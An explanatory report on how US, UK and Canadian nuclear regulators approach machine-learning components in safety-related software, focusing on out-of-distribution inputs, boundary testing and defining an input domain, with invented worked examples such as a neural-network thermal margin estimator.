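# Out-of-distribution inputs, boundary testing and unexpected outputs in nuclear regulators' guidance on software with AI components

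## Safety-related software, machine learning and unfamiliar inputs

Nuclear power plants use software to monitor and control the reactor and, in some designs, to shut it down. Engineers have traditionally written that software as explicit rules. A machine-learning component is a part of a software system whose behaviour engineers fit to data. It can give good answers when its inputs resemble that data, but it can also give a badly wrong answer, with no outward sign of trouble, when the inputs do not. An out-of-distribution input differs from the training data in its values, in how those values combine or in how they change over time.

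Nuclear regulators have begun to ask what evidence a plant should produce before an AI component takes on work that matters for safety. Three of them, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the United States, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in the United Kingdom and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, published a joint paper of principles in 2024. The difficulty is that a plant that runs for decades near the same steady conditions produces a great deal of data about those conditions but almost none about the accidents that safety systems are meant to handle.

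### What makes software safety-related

Software is safety-related if a plant relies on it to shut the reactor down, keep it cooled or limit a radioactive release, whatever technology the software uses. The US definition, in *§ 50.2 Definitions* of the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), covers equipment that a plant relies on during and after a "design basis event", an accident or disturbance that the plant must be designed to withstand. The equipment must keep the reactor's coolant boundary intact, shut the reactor down and keep it safely shut down, or prevent or limit accidents that could expose people off the site to radiation. National classification schemes differ in detail.

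Protection systems do most of this work. A protection system compares measurements with limits and does nothing visible for months or years, until a measurement crosses a limit and the system drops the control rods or starts emergency cooling. A control system constantly adjusts pumps, valves and rods to keep the plant in the state its operators want, and if it fails, the protection system should respond. Monitoring systems gather and display measurements. Advisory systems also interpret the measurements or recommend an action, but a person makes the decision.

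In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a small neural network takes in seven plant measurements: reactor power, coolant pressure, coolant temperature at the core's inlet and at its outlet, coolant flow, control rod position, and the split of power between the top and bottom of the core. It uses these to estimate a thermal safety margin, the percentage by which the heat output of the hottest fuel could rise before the surrounding water could no longer carry the heat away. The margin is about 40% in normal operation. At first, operators see the estimate on a screen as advice, and the protection system does not use it. Later, the plant's owner connects the network to the automatic shutdown system, so that an estimate below 15% triggers a shutdown.

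The network is the same, but it is now safety-related because the plant relies on it to shut the reactor down. An estimate that is too low causes a needless shutdown, and one that is too high can leave the reactor running when it should have stopped. Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023) concluded more generally, in the Oak Ridge National Laboratory study *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, that the requirements on an AI system depend on its function and safety class. The NRC's notional scale of autonomy marks the same shift, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopts this scale in its 2025 technical report, *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*. At levels 1 and 2, the AI assists or augments a human decision. An automatic shutdown would belong at level 4, where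 the machine decides with no human intervention.

Software that only advises operators can still cause harm, because operators who have seen a sensible number every day for two years will tend to believe it on the day it is wrong. US rules leave room for such intermediate cases. In the eCFR, *§ 50.69 Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* has a class for equipment that is not safety-related but still performs safety-significant functions, and the newer Part 53 has a similar one.

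### Law, guidance and industry standards

In the United States, the NRC's regulations are legally binding. Appendix B to Part 50, which CustomsMobile reprints, sets quality assurance requirements for all activities that affect a safety-related function, including design. On a plain reading, these requirements would cover collecting data and training a model if the model had a safety-related function.

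Guidance is a regulator's published account of acceptable ways to meet its legal requirements. It usually isn't binding by itself. A licensee, the organisation that holds a plant's licence and answers for its safety, may choose another way but must then persuade the regulator that it also meets the requirements. Engineering bodies write industry standards, which start out voluntary but can become binding. IEEE 603, a standard for nuclear safety systems from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, became binding on US plants when the NRC wrote the 1991 edition into its regulations. The NRC (2025) proposed adding the 2018 edition, and its draft rule text would let protection systems meet either edition. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 30 October 2026 as the planned date of the final rule.

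In July the NRC (2026) proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing that would, among other changes, let licensees choose a different, internationally aligned quality assurance framework. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance listed February 2027 as the date for the final version. Licensees and vendors (companies that supply licensees with components, models, data or software) cannot rely on the proposal until the NRC issues that version.

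### How engineers assure conventional software

A rule that demands a shutdown if coolant pressure stays below 13 megapascals for half a second needs no machine learning. Engineers record the rule as a requirement, derive a design from it and write the code. They then test the pieces of code, the assembled system and finally the whole against the requirement. This lifecycle is named after the V formed by drawing the steps from requirement to code going down and the tests going back up. At each stage, engineers verify that the work matches the stage before. They also keep records that trace every requirement forward to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement.

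A reviewer can read the code and see that it handles 12 megapascals the same way as 12.9. A few tests on either side of the threshold therefore support a conclusion about every pressure, including untested ones.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), research by the British consultancy for ONR rather than guidance from the regulator, describes the assumptions behind this approach. The approach assumes a complete specification, with an expected behaviour for every input or sequence of inputs. It also assumes that software failures are systematic, meaning that they come from mistakes made during development, which engineers can find with enough review and testing and then remove. UK practice builds the case for a computer-based system on two legs. Production excellence is a demonstration that the developers worked to a high standard from the first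 specification to commissioning, and independent confidence-building measures are a separate, thorough assessment of whether the finished system is fit for purpose.

Adelard expects a system with an AI component to need both compliance with good development practice and independent assessment, but finds that both are weaker for AI. Good practice for developing AI is still unsettled and may date quickly, so compliance with it proves less. Independent assessors can still use static analysis, which examines code without running it, to prove that the program executing the model will not crash. But to check whether the model's answers are right, they can often do little more than feed in inputs and look at the outputs.

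### How a model gets its behaviour

Suppose the margin estimator has 16 internal units. Each unit multiplies the seven measurements by seven weights, adds a constant and passes the total through an S-shaped curve:

h = tanh(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇x₇)

The estimate is a weighted sum of the 16 results plus one more constant. The network therefore has 16 × 8 + 17 = 145 adjustable numbers, which completely determine its behaviour, though real networks can have billions.

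Training sets those numbers. In supervised learning, the usual method for a task like this, each training example pairs an input with the correct output. No instrument measures the thermal margin directly, so the engineers in this example calculate it with a detailed physics simulation that runs too slowly for the control room. Say they produce 100,000 cases. They use 70,000 as training data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the 145 numbers to shrink the average squared gap between estimated and calculated margins. Another 15,000 serve as validation data, on which the engineers check progress and choose between versions. They hold back the last 15,000 as test data and use them to judge the finished network. ("Validation" has a different meaning in conventional software engineering, where it is the check that a finished system does what its users need.)

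If all three sets come from the same pool, the test score measures only how well the network does on cases like those in the pool. Adelard therefore describes test data as completely independent, with a mix of cases that may differ from the mix in the training data. Its analysis mostly assumes that training ends before deployment, because using a model that kept learning in service would require proof that every possible change in its behaviour was safe.

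A written requirement for the estimator might read "estimate the margin to within three percentage points". This states a goal, but the 70,000 training cases define which output belongs to which input, so Adelard concludes that the training data provide the specification of an AI system. The data replace only part of a written specification, because accuracy, response time and permitted use still need to be written down. They specify the behaviour in detail where the cases lie close together. Where there are no cases, the behaviour is unspecified, but the formula still returns a number.

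The network is also hard to trace to its requirements, because none of its 145 numbers corresponds to one. A reviewer who reads them all will learn little about how the network will treat a given input. Correcting an error usually means changing the data and training again, which alters the behaviour on all inputs, including those that the network handled well before. Adelard considers it effectively impossible to eliminate every error from an AI component. That judgement covers components that take in images or video. The margin estimator is simpler, because it has only seven inputs and a computer can work out the right answer for each combination, given time. However, its small size does not help with conditions that nobody simulated.

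### Four kinds of input

| Kind of input | What sets it apart | Example for the margin estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | True readings of a condition the plant is often in | Full power, steady pressure, all coolant pumps running |
| Invalid | At least one reading is false | A dead flow sensor sends zero, or freezes at its last value |
| Rare but valid | True readings of an uncommon condition | One coolant pump stops and flow drops by a quarter |
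| Out-of-distribution | Unlike the training data in values, combination or course over time | Pressure falls while flow and temperatures move together in a way that no training case contains |

The kinds of input overlap because they depend on two separate things, whether the readings are true and whether the training data contain anything similar. A flow sensor frozen at its full-power value gives a reading that looks normal. The reading is invalid from the start, but the input as a whole becomes unfamiliar only when power and temperature change and the flow reading does not. AI can also be used to recognise such faults. According to Enlit's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, engineers at Argonne National Laboratory reported that their diagnostic system identified a faulty sensor at a test facility for sodium-cooled reactor components and explained the problem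 to operators.

Rare but valid inputs are the hardest to handle. The loss of one pump, for example, is rare in the life of a plant, but it is in-distribution for the network if the engineers simulated it many times for training, and out-of-distribution if they left it out. A check that rejected every unusual input would take the estimator out of service during real disturbances, while one that accepted every plausible input would let through some that the network was not trained to handle.

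### Why accidents bring unfamiliar inputs

Suppose the engineers had trained the estimator on plant records instead of simulations. One record a minute for 40 years comes to about 21 million records. If the plant had one notable disturbance a year and each lasted ten minutes, 400 of those records would show a disturbance, or about 0.002%. A serious accident would probably not appear at all. A network that was right on 99.99% of the records would be wrong on about 2,100 of them, and those could include all 400 that show a disturbance.

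The error often arises because the S-shaped curve in each unit flattens at +1 and −1. When a measurement moves far enough outside the range of the training data, the units that respond to it reach the flat part of their curves and the estimate stops changing. Pressure keeps falling and the true margin shrinks towards zero, while the screen shows a steady 28%, well above the 15% that would require a shutdown. In other types of network, the estimate continues in a straight line instead of levelling off. In either case, the output looks no different from one based on familiar inputs.

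An accident can also damage equipment, as when a pipe failure breaks the sensor beside it or disables a pump. The network's input then combines abnormal plant conditions with a false reading. Adelard singles out the failure of other components that interact with the AI as a case where training data are likely to be sparse and unexpected behaviour is more likely. The IAEA expects data-driven methods to perform worse as inputs move further from the scope of their training.

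Some accidents can produce inputs similar to the network's training data. Designers analyse many accidents in advance, and simulations can generate thousands of training cases for them. Some accidents also begin slowly, within familiar conditions, and a correct output in the first minute may be enough. But simulations cannot cover an accident that nobody thought of, or provide correct answers for conditions in which the physics model is wrong.

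### What plants use AI for in late 2026

The most visible uses of AI at nuclear plants are in office work. *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reported in October that nearly all 94 US reactors had received an offer to integrate AI into their operations during the year and that most had accepted. A leading example is NIVA, an assistant from the Californian company Atomic Canyon. One part of it answers questions from regulatory and technical documents and another finds relevant operating experience, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). A troubleshooting assistant was in development. Trey Lauderdale, the company's chief executive, does not expect AI to make operating decisions at plants even in the long term, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese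 summary of the *Spectrum* article.

Other uses are closer to the plant's machinery. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) reports that staff at the US operator Southern Nuclear have built AI tools for maintenance, performance review and risk awareness. The IAEA found that most proposed applications were still in pilot phases, but it gives one clear example of a predictive model in use. The model forecasts how much moisture the steam of a boiling water reactor will carry towards the turbine, and planners use it to design core reloads and schedule operation. A bad forecast could lead to turbine damage and extra radiation exposure for workers, but no shutdown depends on the forecast.

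Research has moved on to reactor control. Larson (2026), in *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, describes work with the US Department of Energy on using AI to automate reactor control at national laboratories. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, reports that engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time. Automatic control does not necessarily involve machine learning, however.

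In 2023 Muhlheim and colleagues at Oak Ridge found that any use of AI at nuclear plants was focused on applications that were not safety-related. None of the deployments that companies and the trade press described in 2025 and 2026 gives a machine-learning component a safety-related function. In November 2026 the NRC still described the sector as increasingly exploring AI, which it now calls "super intelligence"; it says the two terms cover the same systems. The 2023 finding probably still holds, but no one has confirmed it plant by plant, and announcements and news stories may not cover every deployment.

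AI can also affect safety-related systems that have no AI component. Adelard thinks it likely that commercial off-the-shelf products will increasingly contain code written by large language models, and a licensee that buys such a product may not know that it does.

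## What nuclear regulators have said and done so far

The US, UK and Canadian regulators do not appear to have issued guidance specifically for machine learning in safety-related software. They have published principles, commissioned research, run trial reviews and discussed what such guidance might look like. None of this is binding. A licensee who wanted to connect the margin estimator to the shutdown system would still have to rely on rules and guidance that regulators wrote for conventional software.

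### The 2024 paper by three regulators

The main joint document is *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), published by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In a disclaimer, the regulators state that the paper contains neither requirements nor guidance, and that any future guidance will go through each agency's usual process. They also warn that if one regulator accepts a use of AI, the others will not necessarily accept a similar one.

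The regulators sort AI systems by how much harm a failure could do and by how much the system does without a person.

| | People decide, with help from the AI | The AI decides, with a person supervising at most |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3: for example, AI that helps engineers design or maintain safety systems | Region 4: for example, AI in control and protection algorithms |
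| **Failure has little or no direct effect on safety or security** | Region 1: the most flexibility in deployment | Region 2: less time for people to respond to a fault |

Regions 3 and 4 differ in whether someone can check the AI's output before a person or system acts on it. In region 4 there may be no time for a check, so either the AI must work properly or more robust equipment must deal with its failure. The margin estimator clearly belongs in region 4 once it can trigger a shutdown. As a display for operators, it looks like a region 3 system, but only if they can check the estimate in time. The physics simulation that produced its training data is too slow for that, so in a fast accident operators would have little to check the estimate against.

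The lower regions can also affect safety indirectly. The regulators describe an AI system that analyses maintenance data from the turbine plant and recommends doing some jobs less often. The turbine then trips more often, some of those trips shut down the reactor, and the protection system has to act more often than it should. The regulators say their chart does not show how to quantify any of these risks.

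Nuclear regulators say little about unfamiliar inputs. They note that AI systems may perform poorly when real inputs are very different from those in training or testing, and they suggest automatic monitoring for changes in the data. They also warn about moving a model to a new setting. For example, an AI system that detects fires in an auxiliary building may work less well in a room of safety-related equipment if its developers never considered the conditions there.

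The regulators think most AI systems are so complex that testing alone cannot give any significant assurance of safety. They also wrote that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. They therefore rely on the rest of the plant for assurance. They want designers to use the simplest technology that will do the job, provide several independent layers of protection, and consider having conventional systems limit the AI's inputs and outputs. For some uses, they say, the consequences of failure may be so severe that AI would be very hard to justify.

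The regulators did not expect standards for AI in nuclear plants to arrive soon, so they recommended starting from existing nuclear standards. If a plant wanted an AI system to help its control room operators, for example, a regulator could reasonably expect the plant to find the closest existing standards, identify where they do not fit and address the remaining risk. The advice is sensible, but it leaves the hardest technical decisions to the applicant. The regulators do not explain how different an input must be to count as "very different", or how an applicant could show that a monitor would detect such an input.

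### The gap assessment for the NRC

In October 2024 the NRC issued the *Regulatory Framework Gap Assessment for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Applications*, which it had commissioned from the Southwest Research Institute, a US contract research organisation. The institute looked mainly at regulatory guides, the NRC's numbered guidance documents. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the institute asked whether someone could use AI for work within each guide's scope, whether the guide is flexible enough to allow that use, and whether it explains well enough how to evaluate it.

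The assessment covered more than 500 guides, by the NRC's count, and found potential gaps in 71 of them. The institute sorted the gaps into eight categories.

| Category | The potential gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Guides assume that a person does something that an AI system could do |
| Special computations | Guides offer too little help in evaluating calculations that use AI |
| Tests before and during start-up | Test programmes may leave out AI systems, which may need additional tests |
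| Habitability under autonomous operation | Guides aim to keep the control room fit for people; in a plant that runs itself, the aim might become protecting equipment |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | Guides assume that people carry out routine checks |
| Software for safety-related uses | Guides are adequate for AI but may need supplements |
| Radiation safety support | Guides reserve for certified professionals some tasks that AI could support |
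| Training and human factors | It is unclear how operators' training, and the handover of control to them, should change |

The total of 71 is a poor measure of the technical problem because the largest category is periodic testing, monitoring and reporting, where the question is mostly who does a job. A wrong output caused by an unfamiliar input would matter most in special computations, start-up tests and safety-related software. Those gaps could be hard to close even if they involve few guides.

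The institute found fewer conflicts in the regulations themselves. Most regulations require an action without specifying that a person must perform it, or a calculation without specifying the method. The exceptions include the rules for modelling emergency core cooling and fracture toughness (a metal's resistance to cracking), which require physics-based models with particular attributes. A network fitted only to data could not simply replace those models.

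The institute also explained why AI might need more than the existing software guides provide. Machine learning depends on enough good data from a wide range of plant conditions, and an anomalous output is always possible. The institute therefore said that a fail-safe design should detect inputs very different from those used in development, detect anomalous outputs, and have ways to correct errors or stop them from spreading. This advice is more specific than anything the three regulators wrote about unfamiliar inputs, but it comes from a contractor.

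The institute also wanted AI practitioners to recommend checks beyond the usual test on held-back data. That test cannot show how a model handles conditions missing from the whole dataset.

The assessment ended with six recommendations, which Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, summarised for an NRC workshop. Four of them were for new guidance, on these subjects:

- the quality of data for machine learning
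- systematic testing and documentation that cover rare events
- fail-safe design and detection in safety systems
- testing and documentation for computations and predictions

The other two were to study the work of other federal agencies and to run a pilot programme on a technology the industry was likely to use. Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* named the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration as agencies whose work might help. The institute thought a few new guides on common issues would be more practical than adding statements about AI to dozens of existing ones.

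### Nine ways to respond

An NRC working group then considered what to do about the recommendations. In February 2025, Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist at the agency, had explained that as part of the group's work, the NRC was deciding whether it needed one central guide for everyone from its own inspectors to licence applicants (Nextgov, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, 2025).

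By September the group had compared nine options. Dennis listed five as preferred:

- a NUREG, which is a formal NRC report
- a research information letter, which passes research findings to NRC staff
- interim staff guidance, which tells reviewers how to handle an issue until something permanent replaces it
- a desk guide for staff
- a universal regulatory guide for AI

The group considered four options less desirable: revising the existing guides one by one, relying on consensus standards for AI, changing nothing, and starting to make new regulations. It based this judgement on the uses of AI it knew about and on how mature the technology was in the nuclear sector.

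The group had therefore rejected both new law and the status quo, but the five remaining options would help different people. A desk guide might help an inspector but would do little for a vendor, who needs something public and specific to decide which accidents to include in its tests. The group recommended that the option be chosen to suit each subject area, and that the NRC start with topics where AI would affect regulated work, such as online monitoring or cybersecurity.

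The advantage of this phased approach is that the NRC would be writing about real systems. The drawback is that tests for rare events and fail-safe design matter in almost every area, which is why the institute had wanted general guides. If the NRC writes separate guidance for each area, the guidance may be inconsistent, and some areas may have none.

### A mock review

The NRC has also tried reviewing an AI application. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes an exercise in which Argonne National Laboratory prepared a mock safety submission and Sandia National Laboratories supplied the framework for evaluating it. The submission was for software that monitors the sodium purification system at METL, an Argonne test facility for reactors cooled by liquid sodium. The purification system includes a cold trap, which chills the sodium so that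 impurities solidify and stay behind.

The software uses a physics-based model, calibrated on training data, to predict what each sensor should read. It compares the predictions with the actual readings, allowing for uncertainty in both. It then ranks the possible faults by combining any mismatch with each fault's prior probability, meaning how likely the fault was before the reading came in.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such a ranking works. Suppose a temperature reading is far above the prediction and has three possible explanations: a blocked cold trap (prior probability 1%), a faulty temperature sensor (2%) and no fault (97%). The chance of such a reading is 10% if the trap is blocked, 50% if the sensor is faulty and 0.1% if there is no fault. Multiplying each prior by the matching chance gives 0.001, 0.01 and 0.00097. Dividing each by their total, 0.01197, gives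 a probability of 8% for the blocked trap, 84% for the faulty sensor and 8% for no fault.

A fault that nobody put on the list could produce a pattern of readings that all three explanations make extremely unlikely, say 0.001% for a blocked trap, 0.01% for a faulty sensor and 0.0001% for no fault. The products are tiny, but dividing them by their total makes them add up to 100%, and a faulty sensor gets a probability of 65%. The warning sign is the total, which is nearly 4,000 times smaller than before. An operator who sees only the ranking would miss it. Argonne's software may guard against this problem, but a reviewer of any similar tool would need to ask whether it does.

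In the evaluation, reviewers first used a checklist to decide whether the safety analysis was ready for review, and then examined the system itself. The checklist assigns a level from 1 (not addressed) to 4 (comprehensive) to each of these areas: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. For performance, level 1 means nobody knows how well the model does, and level 2 means developers have tested it only on a broad benchmark. Level 3 requires tests on the specific task, and level 4 requires tests with the end user and strong estimates of uncertainty. For transparency, the levels range from a black box to a system that users have an accurate mental model of.

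A model could reach level 4 for performance after months of successful use in ordinary conditions, without being tested on any unfamiliar input. The evaluation comes closest to addressing this under bias and robustness, where reviewers ask whether there will be surprises after deployment, for instance because an assumption no longer holds. The top level for bias and robustness calls for continuous testing, but Vilim and colleagues do not specify what the tests should contain.

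The reviewers asked the applicant more searching questions. They asked how Argonne had divided its data for training, tuning and testing, how it had verified the physics-based parts, how accuracy varied with each input, and what happened when the software had to work without readings from a faulty sensor. They also asked about daily use, including how to set the detection threshold and prior probabilities, check the uncertainty estimates, decide that a sensor was faulty, and determine when to recalibrate. Most of these questions would also suit the margin estimator. But a plot of accuracy against each input separately can look good across the full ranges of pressure and flow and still not show how the software performs on a combination of low pressure and high flow that was missing from the training data.

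Vilim and colleagues concluded that the NRC should consider adopting the checklist, and that applicants do more thorough work when they know the criteria in advance. They also advised developers to think about deployment during research and development, and reviewers to examine it closely. They left for future work the important problem of determining how accurate an AI system must be, based on its effect on plant safety. Without that step, a reviewer who knows that a model is 97% accurate still can't tell whether that is enough.

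The team expected to publish its report in early 2026. It was still presenting a draft on 12 March, according to the programme in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. The NRC's overview of its work on AI in the nuclear industry, last updated in November, does not mention a final version.

### A graded approach to condition monitoring

Condition monitoring uses live data to assess the condition of pumps, valves and other equipment. Plants have traditionally tested much of this equipment at fixed intervals, and monitoring could replace some of those tests. NRC researchers are studying it as an alternative to quarterly tests of check valves, which let fluid flow in only one direction. A model used this way would not shut down or cool the reactor, but if it classified a sticking valve as healthy, staff could leave the valve in place until an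 accident, when the plant needed it to work.

In February 2026 the NRC published a report on how closely it should examine such monitoring. Iyengar (2026), in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*, presented the four factors it uses:

- **The equipment's importance.** The NRC uses the four classes in § 50.69, which depend on whether equipment is safety-related and how significant it is for safety.
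- **The monitoring's function.** It may describe the equipment's present condition, diagnose a fault or predict a future one.
- **The consequences of a monitoring failure.** These include an incorrect action or a malfunction.
- **The maturity of the technology.** The method may be proven or novel.

A simple vibration alarm on an unimportant pump would need little scrutiny, while a new type of neural network that predicts whether a safety-related valve will last until the next refuelling would need much more. The approach resembles the three regulators' chart, with maturity added, and helps reviewers decide where to spend their time. None of the four factors directly covers whether the model's inputs will resemble its training data. Maturity comes closest, but even a proven model can receive unfamiliar inputs after a plant replaces a pump or changes how it operates.

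The NRC is also developing a possible framework for machine learning that helps monitor passive components, such as pipes. According to Iyengar, the framework covers levels of autonomy, reliability and explainability. Companies are already planning more monitoring, though not necessarily with machine learning. In the NRC's *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026), an engineer from the reactor developer TerraPower said that the company's planned plant in Wyoming, whose main safety-related components are air-operated valves, could monitor all its valves continuously, and that the company hoped eventually to monitor nine units from one location. Participants showed considerable interest in using AI to analyse sensor data. The NRC said that the information it gathered would support future guidance "as needed".

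### Research and trials in the UK

ONR has been commissioning research on AI for several years. In 2020 Adelard reviewed the regulator's Safety Assessment Principles, which inspectors use to judge a licensee's safety case. According to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), Adelard found that the principles were strong, but that the more detailed guidance beneath them would need interpretation and additional reasoning before anyone could apply it meaningfully to machine learning.

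The March 2026 report that Adelard wrote for ONR had the broader purpose of characterising AI systems, developing ways of building confidence in them and helping plan a route towards regulating them. Adelard recommends analysing the whole system, including the people who use it, before concentrating on the AI component. ONR concludes from the research that researchers have so far been unable to find suitable ways to assure safety and security where an AI failure would have significant consequences. ONR is more hopeful about combining AI with other technology. It reports indications that a suitable system design may make it possible to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications, which it does not identify.

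ONR has also run regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators and companies work through a proposed use together before any formal application. The latest ran for seven months, to March 2026, and covered two uses of image analysis: finding defects in X-ray images of welds, and characterising and sorting nuclear waste. Both used supervised learning, and neither model would keep learning in service. Participants drafted parts of a mock assurance case, which claimed that the requirements are well enough defined, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will go on meeting them.

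Data was scarce in the weld example, as it is for accidents, because manufacturers make few welds with the defects that the model is supposed to find. ONR advises developers to consider early whether data from other applications, or synthetic data, could fill the gap.

ONR found no fundamental reason why the two concepts would be incompatible with existing regulation, but it stresses that this is not a formal regulatory position. The finding also has little bearing on automatic shutdown. An inspector can look at a weld image again, and ONR notes that a person can check the results of such a narrow system fairly easily, but an operator may not be able to check a shutdown system's output during a fast accident.

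### Work elsewhere

The Canadian regulator's most specific statement on AI appears to be the 2024 joint paper. In its annex, the three regulators list REGDOC-2.5.2, the Canadian design document for reactors, among the existing texts that could apply to AI.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* announced the first results of a similar sandbox for regulators, operators and technology developers. The participants worked on AI for monitoring plants in real time and wrote a mock case for safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). The IAEA's 2025 report on deploying AI belongs to a series of good practices and practical examples. The IAEA was still preparing another document, on the safety and security implications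 of AI, when ONR published its sandbox report in April 2026.

The NRC is also working with French and German organisations, but on how regulators themselves can use language software, for example to classify reports of events at plants. The NRC held its seventh AI workshop on 15 September 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence* page lists the subjects as the agency's internal uses of AI and progress on regulatory and technical considerations for the sector, and mentions no new guidance.

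Two weeks later, an executive order led the NRC to start replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, though older pages still use the original term.

### Does AI need guidance of its own?

The NRC describes its current framework as "generally sufficient" for AI, though more guidance might help in some areas. The argument is that most regulations set out what a plant must achieve and leave the method open. UK law requires licensees to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable but largely leaves them to decide how. ONR goes further than the NRC in believing that this approach suits new technology better than detailed rules, which take time to catch up.

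Flexible rules allow a licensee to propose a machine-learning component, but they do not establish what evidence would be enough. In February 2025, in remarks that Nextgov reported, Dennis said the regulations were "fairly flexible" but that verifying qualities such as explainability against the regulatory standards was more complicated.

In *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, an opinion piece for Fierce Network, communications analyst Steve Saunders argues that the lack of AI-specific rules is already dangerous. Saunders counts four US reactors with AI in live use. Two belong to Constellation Energy, which according to the piece uses AI for predictive maintenance, fuel planning and monitoring core temperatures. The piece gives little evidence of danger, since the experts who express alarm are unnamed and none of the uses described clearly gives AI a safety-related function. It also exaggerates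 how far the US lags behind other countries, as the UK is relying on its existing framework too. Still, the regulators' turbine example shows that AI with no safety function can put extra demands on safety systems.

Industry could take the lead instead, and in September 2025 the working group asked companies whether they would prefer that. Mechanical equipment provides a precedent, since the American Society of Mechanical Engineers writes codes for testing components, which the NRC reviews and can endorse with conditions. Plant operators and vendors also have much of the data and practical experience that good guidance would need. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, argued in 2024 for a flexible framework, and Lamb records that companies asked the NRC for sandboxes on safety-related uses.

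For AI, however, there is not yet a suitable code to endorse. Dennis reported that existing AI standards did not readily address the gaps the institute had found. Industry-led guidance would also let the companies that pay for tests propose how many tests are enough, so the NRC would need its own expertise to challenge those proposals.

The best argument for specific guidance comes from the people who would have to review applications. The working group observed that without such guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it hard to tell whether an application is complete. The mock review supported this view. Guidance does not necessarily require new law. In 2023, Muhlheim and colleagues thought that filling gaps with guidance was the best way to encourage AI without adding regulatory uncertainty.

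The main objection to issuing detailed guidance now is that it could soon be out of date, because methods are changing quickly and there are no safety-related applications to learn from. That is a good reason to wait before recommending particular algorithms or tests, but a weaker reason to leave the basic questions open, since they are much the same for any safety-related use. An applicant needs to know how to define the inputs that a component may handle, which rare events to test and what the plant must do when an input falls outside the permitted range. The Southwest Research Institute raised much of this in 2024, but none of the three regulators appears to have published criteria for judging the answers.

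## Defining which inputs the component may be used on

The input domain of a machine-learning component is the documented set of input conditions for which a licensee has shown the component to be acceptable. Without one, nobody can tell whether a test result applies to an accident, or when to stop relying on the component. An applicant could define the input domain largely from the plant's existing documents.

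### From the accident analysis to a list of gaps

For the margin estimator, the engineers would first list the seven measurements, with the unit, accuracy and delay of each sensor. They would also list the plant states in which the estimator must work, which might be all those with reactor power above 10%.

They would then use the plant's accident analysis, which predicts how each measurement changes in every accident the plant must withstand. For each accident in which the estimator may have to act, they would take the highest and lowest predicted values of each measurement from the first disturbance until the control rods are fully in. Suppose the lowest predicted pressure is 12.4 megapascals (MPa). The sensor may read 0.2 MPa too low, and the engineers allow another 0.2 MPa for errors in the analysis. The estimator therefore needs to handle readings down to 12.0 MPa.

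The next step is to compare these needs with the training data. All the numbers here are invented.

| Measurement | At full power | Needed | In the training data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor power | 100% | 10 to 118% | 10 to 120% | None |
| Coolant pressure | 15.5 MPa | 12.0 to 17.4 MPa | 12.5 to 17.5 MPa | 12.0 to 12.5 MPa |
| Inlet temperature | 292°C | 270 to 305°C | 270 to 310°C | None |
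| Outlet temperature | 326°C | 272 to 345°C | 272 to 345°C | None |
| Coolant flow | 100% | 60 to 105% | 70 to 110% | 60 to 70% |
| Control rod position | 95% withdrawn | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | None |
| Power split (top minus bottom) | −2% | −35 to +25% | −30 to +30% | −35 to −30% |

The engineers can't close a gap by declaring the missing region out of bounds, because an accident may take the plant there anyway. They have to change something or show that other equipment will do the network's job. The flow gap exists because nobody simulated the loss of all four coolant pumps, so the engineers could run those simulations and retrain the network. They could close the power-split gap by requiring operators to keep the reactor closer to balance, so that accidents start from a milder state.

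The pressure gap may need no new data. If the plant also has the conventional rule that triggers a shutdown when pressure stays below 13 MPa for half a second, that rule will usually have acted before pressure reaches 12.5 MPa. In a large break, pressure could fall below 12.5 MPa within the half second, but the rule would still trigger the shutdown without the estimator. The record must name the rule, because lowering the 13 MPa threshold later would reopen the gap.

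Accident analysis has a weakness as a source of training requirements, because analysts often make pessimistic assumptions so that one severe case can represent many milder ones. This works for a fixed threshold, since a rule that acts in time in the worst case should also act in time in milder ones. But a network that is right about the worst case can still be wrong about a milder one, so the engineers need simulations across the whole range of cases, not just the extremes.

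### Why minimum and maximum values are not enough

Suppose every training case with flow at 75% comes from steady operation on three pumps, with power reduced to 70%. Then one pump stops while the reactor is at full power. For the first few seconds, flow is 75%, power is still close to 100% and the temperature readings have barely changed. Every reading lies within its range in the table, but no training case combines them.

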